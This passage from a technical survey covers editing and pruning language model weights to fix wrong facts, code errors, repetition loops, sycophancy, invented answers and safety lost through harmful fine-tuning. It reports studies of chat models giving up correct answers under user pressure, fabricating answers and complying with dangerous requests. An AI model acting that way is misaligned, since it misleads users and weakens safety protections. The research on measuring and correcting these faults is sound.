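MEMIT inserted those 10,000 facts in one batch. Model owners are more likely to discover mistakes gradually and edit an already edited model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this by editing GPT-J one fact at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, answers about related subjects got steadily worse, and eventually the model collapsed. ROME inserted every fact until the collapse, which a single edit could cause. MEMIT failed to insert some facts, but it withstood such edits better, and the model forgot gradually for much longer before collapsing. This difference fits the one-neuron example, in which only ROME makes very large changes to reach its target.

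Developers have responded to such problems mainly by narrowing a method's stated purpose or proposing a new method. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to edit many facts, and refer readers to MEMIT for editing at that scale. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that MEMIT still compromises between preserving old knowledge and adding new knowledge. They confine each edit to directions that the keys for old knowledge do not use.

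If K₀ contains the keys to preserve, an edit Δ leaves their values unchanged when ΔK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit takes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, computes K₀K₀ᵀ and finds its eigenvectors. It keeps those with eigenvalues below 0.01, along which the keys hardly vary, as the columns of a matrix U. The projection P = UUᵀ removes everything outside these directions, and the edit becomes

Δ = R × KₙᵀP × (KₚKₚᵀP + KₙKₙᵀP + I)⁻¹

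Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to protect. The identity matrix I keeps the change small.

In the layer with two neurons, suppose preserved facts never activate the second neuron. P then allows changes only to that neuron's output weights. If we ignore the effect of I, adding 2 to the second neuron's weight gives the subject's key (1, 1) the value (1, 3) and leaves the value of (1, 0) unchanged. But if the subject's key were (1, 0), the projection would reduce it to zero and no edit could change its value. An edit under this protection therefore works only if the new fact's key lies partly outside the preserved directions.

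Fang and colleagues made 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. The table gives percentages on the same three measures as before.

| Version | New answer preferred | Same, reworded | Related subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| ROME | 64.40 | 61.42 | 49.44 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |

AlphaEdit was far better than the older methods here. MEMIT's poor result depends partly on the model, since it still inserted 98.55% of the facts in GPT-J. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee is limited, as the last column shows, because accuracy on related subjects still fell by more than 21 points. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, since the small eigenvalues are not exactly zero.

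Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated these experiments with the published code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and got nearly the same results on all three measures. They then made up to 10,000 edits, testing after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, and got worse after about 5,000. Making many edits also lowered scores on BoolQ and HellaSwag, which test reading and common sense, and on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses the right requests. An owner who only corrects facts could therefore weaken a model's safety training without noticing.

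AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to differences in architecture. Even in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from the same family as the original test model, 2,000 edits lowered accuracy on related subjects from 85.12% to 59.97%.

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce one result that matters for ordinary use. CounterFact's consistency score compares text that the model writes about a subject with reference texts that fit the new fact. Fang and colleagues reported that editing raised Llama-3-8B's score from 24.14 to 32.40, but Suresh and Hariharan measured 3.55 before editing and 3.44 after. They call this an open question, not a proven error. For now, there is good evidence that the edited model prefers the new answer in a direct comparison, but weaker evidence that the new fact appears when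 the model writes freely.

An owner who keeps the original weights and a list of all corrections can instead apply the whole list to the original model in one batch. MEMIT's results on GPT-J suggest that this would do less damage than thousands of successive edits, though the owner would need to test it on their own model.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their causal tracing. When they edited GPT-2 XL at many layers and tokens, the edits that held up best under rewording were in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. But Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where causal tracing suggests a fact is stored is a poor guide to which feed-forward layer to edit.

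Both findings can be true because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Suppose tracing points to layer 15 for one fact and layer 19 for another, but edits work best at layer 19 for the first and layer 15 for the second. Both averages are layer 17, even though tracing gives the wrong layer for each fact.

The structure of a transformer also makes a mismatch plausible, because an edited layer can add the new answer to the residual stream even if a different layer supplied the old one. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence of where the fact was stored before. Their tracing results are consistent with this, since restoring a single feed-forward block had almost no effect.

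Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a traced location does not show whether edits work better where tracing finds a stronger effect, whether that location is necessary, or whether it is the best one. Answering these questions requires making the same edit elsewhere. Many earlier papers on localisation omitted this comparison and treated the edit's success as confirmation.

The lesson for localisation depends on what the correction does. For pruning, an importance score only has to predict the effect of removal. A weight edit that adds new information must be made where that information can reach the output, which is a different problem. The better way to choose a layer for such an edit is to try several on a set of test facts and pick the one with the best results, even if tracing identifies a different layer.

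The choice of components still matters. *Precise Localization of Memories* also applied FiNE's update to the neurons that Knowledge Neurons selected. In GPT-J, this inserted 66.6% of the facts, compared with 99.8% for the neurons that FiNE selected. FiNE scores neurons by how much they contribute to a particular output word, which is closer to what the edit has to change.

### Repairing code from a single failure

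A code model can fail because of one wrong token. *Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that called `distance.manhattan()`, which does not exist, instead of `distance.cityblock()`. The paper's method, MINT, repairs such a failure using only that one example and does not need a covariance matrix.

MINT first uses gradients and activations to shortlist the ten feed-forward neurons that contribute most to the wrong token. It then calculates a direction that leads from the wrong token to the right one. Every token in the vocabulary corresponds to a vector in the model's last layer, and the direction s is the difference between the vectors of the two tokens, scaled to a standard length. A neuron with weights r gets the new weights

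r′ = (r + αs) / (1 + α)

For r = (1, 0), s = (0, 1) and α = 0.5, the result is (0.67, 0.33). MINT uses the smallest α that makes the right token as likely as possible.

Finally, it tries the patch on each of the ten neurons and keeps the patch that most narrows the gap between the two tokens. If the right token is still not the most likely, it patches another neuron. After five failed patches, it stops and restores the original weights. The method needs the trial step because, as Gu and colleagues point out, the neurons that cause a failure are not always the ones that fix it when changed. Hase and colleagues draw the same distinction for facts.

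The table shows the percentage of correct tokens before and after repair on three kinds of code.

| Model | Python | Assembly code | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 76.2 → 87.0 | 91.3 → 97.4 | 51.3 → 68.9 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 81.0 → 93.5 | 92.2 → 98.3 | 61.9 → 86.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 77.3 → 88.5 | 82.5 → 87.7 | 58.0 → 80.9 |

On average, each successful repair changed one neuron and took between 12 and 32 seconds. Gu and colleagues started each repair from a fresh copy of the model and measured these scores on the repaired examples themselves. The table therefore shows how often a repair works, but not whether the model became better at programming or how many repairs one model can take.

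To test wider effects, they wrote 450 short examples in 15 groups. In one group, the model's usual token is `return` and the repair replaces it with another keyword, such as `break`. They checked whether the repair carried over to other examples in the group and whether it spread to other groups. Accuracy on the related examples rose by 27.3 to 67.5 points, depending on the model, while the unwanted effect on unrelated examples was 5.3 to 15.6 points. However, a repair can score well on this test by replacing `return` with `break` in several different pieces of code, which a programmer who wanted to correct one misplaced `return` might consider a new fault.

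Patching neurons from a random shortlist also consistently corrected the failures, but it had almost no effect on related examples. Evidently, many different neurons can be patched to correct a single prediction. Correcting the original example is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right neuron. Results on new examples of the same mistake are more informative.

Even repairs within one line can interfere with each other. In one shell command, MINT corrected every wrong token, but the repaired model wrote `path_to` where the original model had correctly written `path/to`.

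### Removing weak directions from one layer

Sometimes deleting part of a weight matrix makes a model more accurate, with no new answer to insert. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, call their method layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. It uses the same singular value decomposition as the SVD edit that Merullo and colleagues tried against memorised text:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

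in which u and v are directions of length 1 and the singular values σ go from largest to smallest. LASER keeps the first few parts in a chosen layer and deletes the rest. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 0.5 and the edit deletes the last part, the output for an input of length 1 changes by at most 0.5.

Sharma and colleagues report that removing weak singular directions from a matrix often improves language models significantly, across several models and datasets, and requires no additional data or weights. This is surprising because removing them is normally a way to compress a matrix, and it usually reduces accuracy. The weak directions may interfere with knowledge held in the strong ones, much as memorised labels did in Merullo and colleagues' image classifier.

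LASER cannot target a particular wrong fact, because its calculation does not refer to specific facts. The owner also has to choose a layer and how much to delete, and needs questions with known answers to compare the options. Those questions should cover arithmetic and obscure facts, the areas where Merullo and colleagues' edit did the most damage.

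## Sycophancy, invented answers and lost safety training in chat models

Developers train chat models to satisfy users, and as a result a model may give up a correct answer because the user objects (sycophancy) or invent an answer when it lacks the information (hallucination). It may also start to comply with dangerous requests after a customer trains it further. These faults are harder to remove than a hidden trigger because the same behaviour is often right. A model should change its answer when the user's objection is correct, and it should follow most instructions. An edit that only suppresses the behaviour can make the model reject valid corrections or refuse harmless requests.

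### How researchers test for sycophancy

In the usual test, researchers ask a question, reply to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then ask for a final answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran this test on open chat models of 7 to 70 billion weights in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and replaced 81.11% of its correct answers with wrong ones. Mistral-7B apologised 95.31% of the time but abandoned only 36.42% of its correct answers, so it makes sense to measure apologies and changed answers separately. The 70-billion-weight Llama-2 still gave up 76% of its correct answers, so size did not help much.

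A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on this test. A fair evaluation also needs cases where the user is right, or where the model should contradict the user without being asked to reconsider.

### Twenty neurons in a small model

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, look for feed-forward neurons that react to a false statement and also influence whether the reply begins with "No" or "Yes". Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely. The model's decision is summarised as

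F = logit("No") − logit("Yes")

The prompts come in pairs, one with a false premise and one with a true one. For example, a pair might ask whether the capital of France is London and whether it is Paris. The score of neuron k is

Iₖ = cₖ × (aₖ(false premise) − aₖ(true premise))

Here aₖ is the neuron's activation, and cₖ, which can be computed from the weights alone, is the amount that one unit of activation adds directly to F. A neuron with a c of 0.5 whose activation changes by 2 scores 1. Another with a c of 0.01 whose activation changes by 20 scores only 0.2, because its activation has little direct effect on the answer. The score avoids one weakness of *Fairness Pruning*, which measured only the change in activation.

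Liu and colleagues call the score signed, but they combine scores across prompts with a root mean square, which discards the sign. The ranking can therefore mix neurons that favour "No" with neurons that favour "Yes". Scoring takes two forward passes per prompt and no gradients.

They tested Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion weights and about 147,000 feed-forward neurons, on 30 factual questions. After each correct answer, the user replied "Are you sure? I think" followed by a wrong answer. The original model gave in on 36.7% of the questions. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero lowered this rate to 0% and changed the model's replies from apologies to "Yes, I am absolutely sure". Because the test had only 30 questions, the true rate after this edit could still be as high as 10%. In Qwen3-4B, removing 50 neurons lowered the rate from 60% to 16.7%, and its replies still hedged.

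The same edit also damaged the 2B model's ability to correct users' mistakes. On 200 prompts that assume a common misconception, the model corrected the user 51.5% of the time before Liu and colleagues removed ten neurons, and never afterwards. Asked "The capital of France is London, right?", the edited model replied "Yes, that is correct", then said that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. Scoring only the first word would overstate the loss, but contradicting itself is still a fault. The sycophancy edit by Shapira and colleagues had a comparable side effect, since their pruned models accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources.

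Liu and colleagues attribute both results to neurons that make the model second-guess a statement, whether the user's or its own. A simpler explanation is that the score selects neurons that affect the choice between "No" and "Yes", and that without them the model starts its reply with "Yes". Answering "Yes" to a false claim about London means agreeing with the user's mistake, while answering "Yes" to "Are you sure?" means defending the model's own answer. If this is right, the edit works only for certain wordings, and a user who objected with "Isn't that wrong?" might still get a sycophantic "Yes". Repeating the test with differently worded objections would help decide between the two explanations.

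The neurons also don't act independently, although the score assumes they do. Of 16 false premises, the 2B model corrected 14 before the edit, 9 without the first two neurons and 4 without the first five. Removing the first neuron alone changed one answer and removing the second alone changed two, but removing both changed five. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on random halves of the 16 prompts, and no corrections remained in any run after five neurons were removed. This is hard to reconcile with the four corrections that remained on the full set, because a random half should contain two of them on average.

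The paper's main sycophancy results include no comparison with random neurons, but they do include a check on the prompts. Each of three changes to the prompts recovered 30 to 35 of the same 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B. These neurons responded both to false content and to pressure from the user.

Removing high-scoring neurons did not always change the behaviour they were chosen for. In Qwen3-4B, removing the 50 top neurons for sycophancy lowered F by 80%. The same procedure found 50 high-scoring neurons for each of six other behaviours, including recalling facts, detecting mathematics and writing code, but removing them had no effect. Even removing 200 neurons chosen for factual recall changed at most one of 16 answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that removal works when chat training opposes an earlier tendency of the model, such as agreeing with the speaker, and feed-forward neurons carry that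 opposition.

The reverse edit, doubling the output weights of ten neurons, raised the share of misconceptions that the 2B model corrected from 52% to 88%, and the 4B model's share from 49% to 63%. Multiplying the weights by five made the text less coherent. Under either explanation of what the neurons do, doubling their weights could make the model give in more often when a user challenges a correct answer, so an owner would have to test for this before using the edit.

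### Training a few attention heads instead

Chen and colleagues ranked attention heads by path patching, using two conversations. In one, the user says "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" and in the other "I do think that is true, are you sure?" They replaced a head's output in the first conversation with its output from the second, then measured how much this reduced an apology's share of the combined logits of an apology and "Yes, I'm sure". In Llama-2-13B, about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect, and the strongest reduced the apology's share by 5.1%.

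As a check, the researchers replaced the outputs of the strongest heads with their averages (mean ablation), one head after another. The model had apologised every time before this, but afterwards it did so in only 18% of cases. Its accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to at least 40%.

To correct the model, however, they fine-tuned only the selected heads. In the training conversations, the model stands by its correct answers but apologises for wrong ones and revises them, a distinction that removing a head cannot teach. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-13B.

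| Version | Doesn't apologise | Keeps correct answers | School mathematics | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 | 23.2 |
| All weights trained | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| 64 selected heads trained | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 | 20.7 |
| 64 random heads trained | 60.1 | 74.1 | | |

Training the selected heads reduced sycophancy more than training the whole model did, and it mostly avoided the damage to mathematics and coding performance. In the 70-billion-weight model, training the whole model cut the coding score from 37.8% to 8.9%, while training 192 heads cut it only to 36.6%.

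The choice of heads explains only part of this success. Training 64 random heads raised the share of correct answers kept by 55 points, compared with 68 for the chosen heads, though results varied more between runs. Training small matrices added throughout the network, a technique similar to *SCALPEL*'s, also preserved general abilities and kept 79.7% of correct answers. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the training examples and from changing few weights.

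The improvement hardly carried over to a different kind of sycophancy. When users stated an opinion before asking a question about philosophy, politics or language research, the original model's answer matched their view 83.5% of the time and the tuned model's 81.3%.

### Neurons that predict invented answers

*Wrong facts and faulty code* covered correcting one known mistake at a time. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for a more general cause of mistakes in neurons that are active whenever a model makes up an answer.

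They asked each model questions from TriviaQA ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without saying that it didn't know. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the actual answer. For each token, a neuron's contribution is

contribution = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the whole block's output vector

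If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.2 to a total of length 10, its contribution is 0.2/10, or 0.02. Gao and colleagues averaged this ratio over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens.

They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the answer tokens of wrong responses. Its negative examples included the answer tokens of correct responses and the other tokens of both kinds of response, so that it would ignore neurons that are active for any factual claim or any text. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the neurons' contributions. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the neurons that keep a positive weight are the "H-neurons". Gao and colleagues set the penalty based on how well the classifier worked and how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the selected neurons suppressed.

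In six models with 4 to 70 billion weights, the method selected between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand feed-forward neurons, or about 35 of 348,160 in Gemma-3-4B. The classifiers judged 70% to 84% of new TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. In five of the six models, they also did better than the random-neuron classifiers at spotting confident answers about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were right only 43.1% of the time, worse than guessing.

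To test whether the neurons cause the fault or only predict it, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted false premises, relied on misleading documents, abandoned correct answers when challenged and followed harmful instructions. All four became more common as the factor rose, with some exceptions. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one example of it.

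The average slope was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. These are probably percentage points per unit of the factor, which would mean that going from normal activity to none lowers compliance by only about 2 or 3 points.

Gao and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness a critical challenge and write that simple suppression or amplification is not enough, but they give no figure for the loss. It could matter when people give a model documents because its knowledge is out of date. One of the tests counts an answer as over-compliant when the model follows a supplied document that contradicts what it has learned. The documents in the test are false, but suppressing the neurons might make a model ignore up-to-date ones too.

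### Re-tests of the hallucination neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma-3-4B and a medical version of it. As few as two to nine neurons were enough to predict wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on TriviaQA for Gemma.

Setting nine neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. The random control, apparently the same number of neurons from the same layers, gave 48.2%. In the medical model, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%, while the random control gave 50.4%. Cavus and colleagues take these differences as confirmation that the neurons affect the answers. As a way to correct the model, though, the edit is disappointing because accuracy fell. The edited models may have improved by admitting ignorance more often, but this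 test cannot detect that because it counts refusals as wrong answers. The researchers did not test general abilities, and they point out that general damage could explain the effect.

The selected neurons were not unique either. Of 22 neurons selected for Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the method had not selected. If two neurons have nearly the same activations, the classifier needs only one, and small differences in the data determine which it keeps. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave partly overlapping sets, with an average Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.69. This does little harm to a detector, since either neuron works, but it is a serious problem for pruning because the remaining neurons may continue to do the same thing.

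Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six domains in five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 when a classifier trained on one domain was tested on another. Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer between their three sets of questions, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868, probably because all three sets asked for short facts. Vaddi and Vaddi also included tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code. A wrong answer on those tasks is more a misjudgement than an invention, so the poor transfer may partly reflect how broadly they defined hallucination. Either way, an owner who wants to reduce invented answers in legal work can't rely on neurons found with trivia questions.

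### Pruning after harmful fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data. If that data contains even a few harmful answers, the model can lose the safety training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya et al., 2024) tries to restore that safety training by pruning the model after fine-tuning. Other defences act before or during fine-tuning, and many of them fail when it uses large update steps or runs for a long time.

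The method runs 2,000 harmful requests with harmful answers through the fine-tuned model, scores each weight with Wanda (weight times activation) and sets the weights with the highest scores to zero. The calculation takes about two and a half minutes for a model with 7 billion weights.

In the main experiments, the customer's data contained 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. A separate classifier checks the model's answers to 1,000 dangerous requests, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers it flags. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

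| Customer's task | Harmful score, before pruning | Harmful score, after pruning | Task score, before pruning | Task score, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79.4 | 64.6 | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| News topics | 79.6 | 69.5 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| School mathematics | 77.8 | 65.3 | 21.9 | 16.1 |
| General instructions | 73.8 | 60.5 | 43.3 | 41.8 |

The loss was small for film reviews, but the mathematics model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers. Pruning also lowered the harmful score on the film review task from about 80% to 64.8% for Mistral-7B and 59.4% for Gemma-7B.

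The pruned model was still not safe, because it gave harmful answers to almost two-thirds of dangerous requests. The same model fine-tuned on film reviews without any harmful examples gave harmful answers to 52.3%, so the harmful examples had added 27.1 points. Pruning removed 14.8 of those points, a little over half. When the customer's data was harmless, pruning did not lower the rate of harmful answers.

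The paper reports pruning 20% of weights for most tasks, but its film review results match those it lists elsewhere for 10%. Pruning 25% lowered the harmful score to 57.0% but also reduced film review accuracy to 80.1%.

The pruned weights are probably not specifically harmful ones. In a comparison across different amounts of harmful training data, scoring the weights on harmful examples gave an average harmful score of 67.4%, and scoring them on harmless examples gave 68.5%. Pruning the largest weights, which requires no examples, gave 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for 1,000 harmful examples. Unpruned models score close to 80%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the harmful examples. One likely reason is that the method has no reference examples. Subtracting a reference score, as Hatefi and colleagues do for toxicity, might make the selection more specific and preserve more of the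 model's performance on the customer's task.

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), a later comparison, reported more favourable but uneven results. Models pruned with Antidote had an average harmful score of 26.3%, ranging from 12.9% to 37.1% over four settings, with large differences between repeated runs. The average was 1.4% in a second version, which apparently also filtered harmful examples out of the customer's data before training. The two papers probably used different starting models, so their scores are not directly comparable. Within the later paper, filtering seems to have helped much more than pruning, and it lowered task accuracy by only about one point. A company that can see its customers' data should therefore filter it first and treat pruning as an extra precaution.

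Removing components can also weaken safeguards that still work, so anyone who edits a model should repeat its safety tests afterwards.

### Model size and use by developers

*Perturbation Probing* came from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and researchers from Alibaba Cloud and Dolby Laboratories contributed to the studies of attention heads and Antidote. The edited models are open, however, and their sizes differ a lot between methods.

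| Method | Source | Model sizes, billions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sycophancy neurons | Liu and colleagues | 2 and 4 |
| Training selected heads | Chen and colleagues | 7 to 70 |
| Scaling hallucination neurons | Gao and colleagues | 4 to 70 |
| Removing hallucination neurons, re-test | Cavus and colleagues | 4 |
| Pruning after harmful fine-tuning | Huang and colleagues | 7 |

The most striking result comes from the smallest model, in which sycophancy disappeared completely on 30 questions. Liu and colleagues found the behaviour less concentrated in a model with 4 billion weights. They also measured the ratio between how much the last feed-forward block adds to the decision and how much the residual stream already carries. Removing neurons usually worked when this ratio was above about 0.3. It was 1.06 in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and 0.23 in one with 14 billion. The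 ratio did not fall steadily with size, and they think the method of chat training matters more.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports removing 16 feed-forward layers from Qwen2.5-72B, one at a time. The layers influenced sycophancy through several pathways, some of which promoted agreement with the user while others helped the model detect errors. Removing a few neurons is less likely to correct sycophancy in such a model, and removing the wrong ones could make it worse.

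Instead of pruning, developers of large chat models can train them on examples of when to give way and when to stand firm, which most users cannot do. The results for attention heads suggest that this training needs to change only a small share of the weights. Pruning is more useful to someone who has only a finished model and a few examples of the fault.

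## How many examples are needed, and which ones

Some of the corrections described so far start from a single failure, and others from thousands of labelled texts. The table compares the main methods. Tuning data are the examples the owner uses to choose settings, such as how many components to remove.

| Method | Target examples | Reference examples | Labels | Computation | Tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
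| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | none | 500 clean images | class of each image | 2,000 rounds of mask training | a network with a known backdoor |
| Pruning by channel norm | none | none | none | 3 seconds | ideally a few clean images |
| COAR-EDIT | 1 to 25 | 10 to 50 | class of each image | up to 100,000 runs per image | a labelled validation set for some edits |
| PCA-EGEM | none | 25 to 700 per class | class of each image | a direct formula, no training | held-out clean examples |
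| Relevance pruning for toxicity | 93 prompts | 128 web texts | toxicity scores | one forward and one backward pass per text | no separate set |
| AURA | 500 toxic comments | 2,000 harmless comments | toxic or harmless | one forward pass per comment | none |
| ProFS | 50 to 500 toxic texts | as many harmless texts | which text of a pair is toxic | 16 seconds for GPT-2-medium | cross-validation |
| Finding skill heads by regression | about 100 questions | none | correct answers | 100 to 300 runs of all questions | the same skill, with several settings |
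| Curvature edit against recitation | none | 20 million tokens | none | forward and backward passes over all tokens | some memorised passages |
| ROME | 1 fact | 100,000 activation vectors | the new answer | 2 seconds per edit | test facts for choosing a layer |
| MINT | 1 wrong token | none | the right token | 12 to 32 seconds | none |
| H-neurons | 1,000 wrong answers | 1,000 correct answers | correct answers, marked answer tokens | ten answers per question | more trivia questions |

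A small number in one column often comes with a large one in another, such as ROME's activation vectors or COAR-EDIT's runs per image.

### Four uses of examples

Claims of "little data" usually refer to the examples used to score the components. The network's owner also needs examples to choose how many components to change, test the repair on new inputs, and detect damage to other abilities.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, keep these four uses separate. The Gemma 4 chat models often get stuck when writing a long list. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave mostly correct names at first, then wrote "Volans" for the last 41 entries. The researchers needed only one looping answer to score its neurons. To choose an edit, they generated 128 answers for each version of the model, using eight prompts and eight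 random seeds, with and without the model's reasoning mode. They tested the chosen edits on six other prompts and eight new seeds, and checked for damage with five benchmarks.

On the new prompts, looping answers fell from 46 of 384 to 12 across four models. Four of the six prompts were rewordings of earlier ones, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of list. Five random edits per model served as controls. In one of the four models, and in another with reasoning switched on, these controls did not show that the choice of components mattered.

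Measuring the fault can take more data than finding the components. Ma and colleagues scored neurons for price bias on 64 prompts per product, but needed 6,400 answers per product to measure the bias. They also chose their cut-offs by comparing several versions of the edit.

If a repaired model makes no mistakes on n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. Checking whether the repair has reduced accuracy elsewhere can take more. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, this is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1 point with 2,500, so a loss of 3 points is too small to detect reliably with 100 questions. Testing the original and repaired models on the same questions makes the comparison less noisy.

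Tests for damage must also use questions that the model could answer before the edit. Martra and colleagues left out GSM8K because Llama-3.2-1B solved only 5.5% of the problems before the edit, which left little room for the score to fall.

### The sampling error of a score

A component's average score is an estimate, because another set of examples would give a different average. If the score varies between examples with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average over n independent examples is

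σ / √n

Halving the error takes four times as many examples.

Suppose neuron A has a true average of 0.5, neuron B has 0.4, and σ is 0.5 for both. In a sample of ten, A might average 0.38 and B 0.47, so B would rank first. In a sample of 1,000, typical averages would be 0.51 and 0.39, so A would correctly rank first. The table gives the chance of a wrong order if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

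| Examples | Standard error of each average | Standard error of the difference | Chance that B ranks above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.224 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.022 | less than 0.001% |

Scoring both neurons on the same examples helps rank them correctly if their scores rise and fall together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of ranking the neurons in the wrong order with ten examples falls to 26%.

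Extra reference examples cannot fully make up for a shortage of target examples. If both sets have the same standard deviation σ, the standard error of the contrast Dₖ is √(σ²/n_T + σ²/n_R), where n_T and n_R are the numbers of target and reference examples. With σ = 0.5 and ten examples in each set, the standard error is 0.224. Increasing the number of reference examples to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.158, the error that comes from the ten target examples alone.

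Choosing the top few of many thousands of components is harder than ordering two. If 100,000 neurons had no effect on the behaviour, their true averages would be zero, but with ten examples and the same σ, the highest would score about 0.7 by chance, well above neuron A. With 1,000 examples, it would score about 0.07. For 1,000 attention heads with no effect, the highest chance score at ten examples would be about 0.5. Ranking heads therefore takes fewer examples than ranking neurons, if their scores vary equally.

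All this assumes that the examples are independent. Ten rewordings of one prompt provide less information than ten independent prompts. For example, Martra and colleagues' 70 English prompt pairs combine only 14 pairs of groups with five sentence templates.

### Whether the same components are selected again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat localisation as estimation and report its uncertainty. They measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2-small on one kind of sentence and found that the effects varied a lot from one sentence to the next. Approximating the effects with gradients added further error. When they drew 100 new samples from their data, with replacement, and repeated the whole selection on each, the resulting circuits differed greatly between samples.

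Scores from a single example are the least reliable. When Lazaridis and colleagues scored neurons on several looping answers to the same prompt, the overlap between the answers' top 100 neurons averaged only 0.097 in one model and 0.205 in another. They therefore used the scores to find candidates and full answers to choose among them.

The wording and language of the examples matter as well as their number. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching each template separately. It also presents a gradient method whose selections vary less between samples of 1,000 prompts. In the two Llama models that Martra and colleagues tested, the top 1% of neurons for English prompts and the top 1% for Spanish prompts shared 23% to 33% of their members (a Jaccard index of 0.130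 to 0.200). That is far more than chance would produce, but too little to assume that an English edit covers Spanish.

Heads are selected more consistently than neurons in the one direct comparison here. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) repeated its selection with five random seeds in protein language models, which process amino acids instead of words. The table shows how many of the components selected at least once were selected with at least four of the seeds.

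| Model | Attention heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | 149 of 180 (83%) | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) |
| ESM-C | 102 of 124 (82%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

The paper suggests that part of the difference arises because the method keeps a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer, whether or not that many matter.

Different examples can lead to different selections of components but nearly the same effect. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used two different draws of examples to select connections in Gemma-2-2B. The two selections had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, yet they reduced each behaviour by nearly the same amount. This method steers the model with an average over many features, so replacing a few of them hardly changes the result. Pruning does not average in this way, so an unstable selection is a greater problem for it, as with the near-duplicate neurons that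 Cavus and colleagues found.

To make the selection depend less on particular examples, *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps only components that stay selected when random parts of the data are removed. On image classifiers, with 1,000 random deletions per run, the overlap between the components selected in different runs exceeded 0.95 even for the least stable classes. The repeated runs apparently used new deletions from the same images, so this figure does not show how much the selection would change with a new set of images. Model owners can do something similar with little computation by storing every component's score on every example, averaging the scores over random subsets of examples, and keeping the components that rank highly in most subsets. If a component's overall score is a simple average over examples, this needs no further runs of the model.

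### Lessons from calibration data

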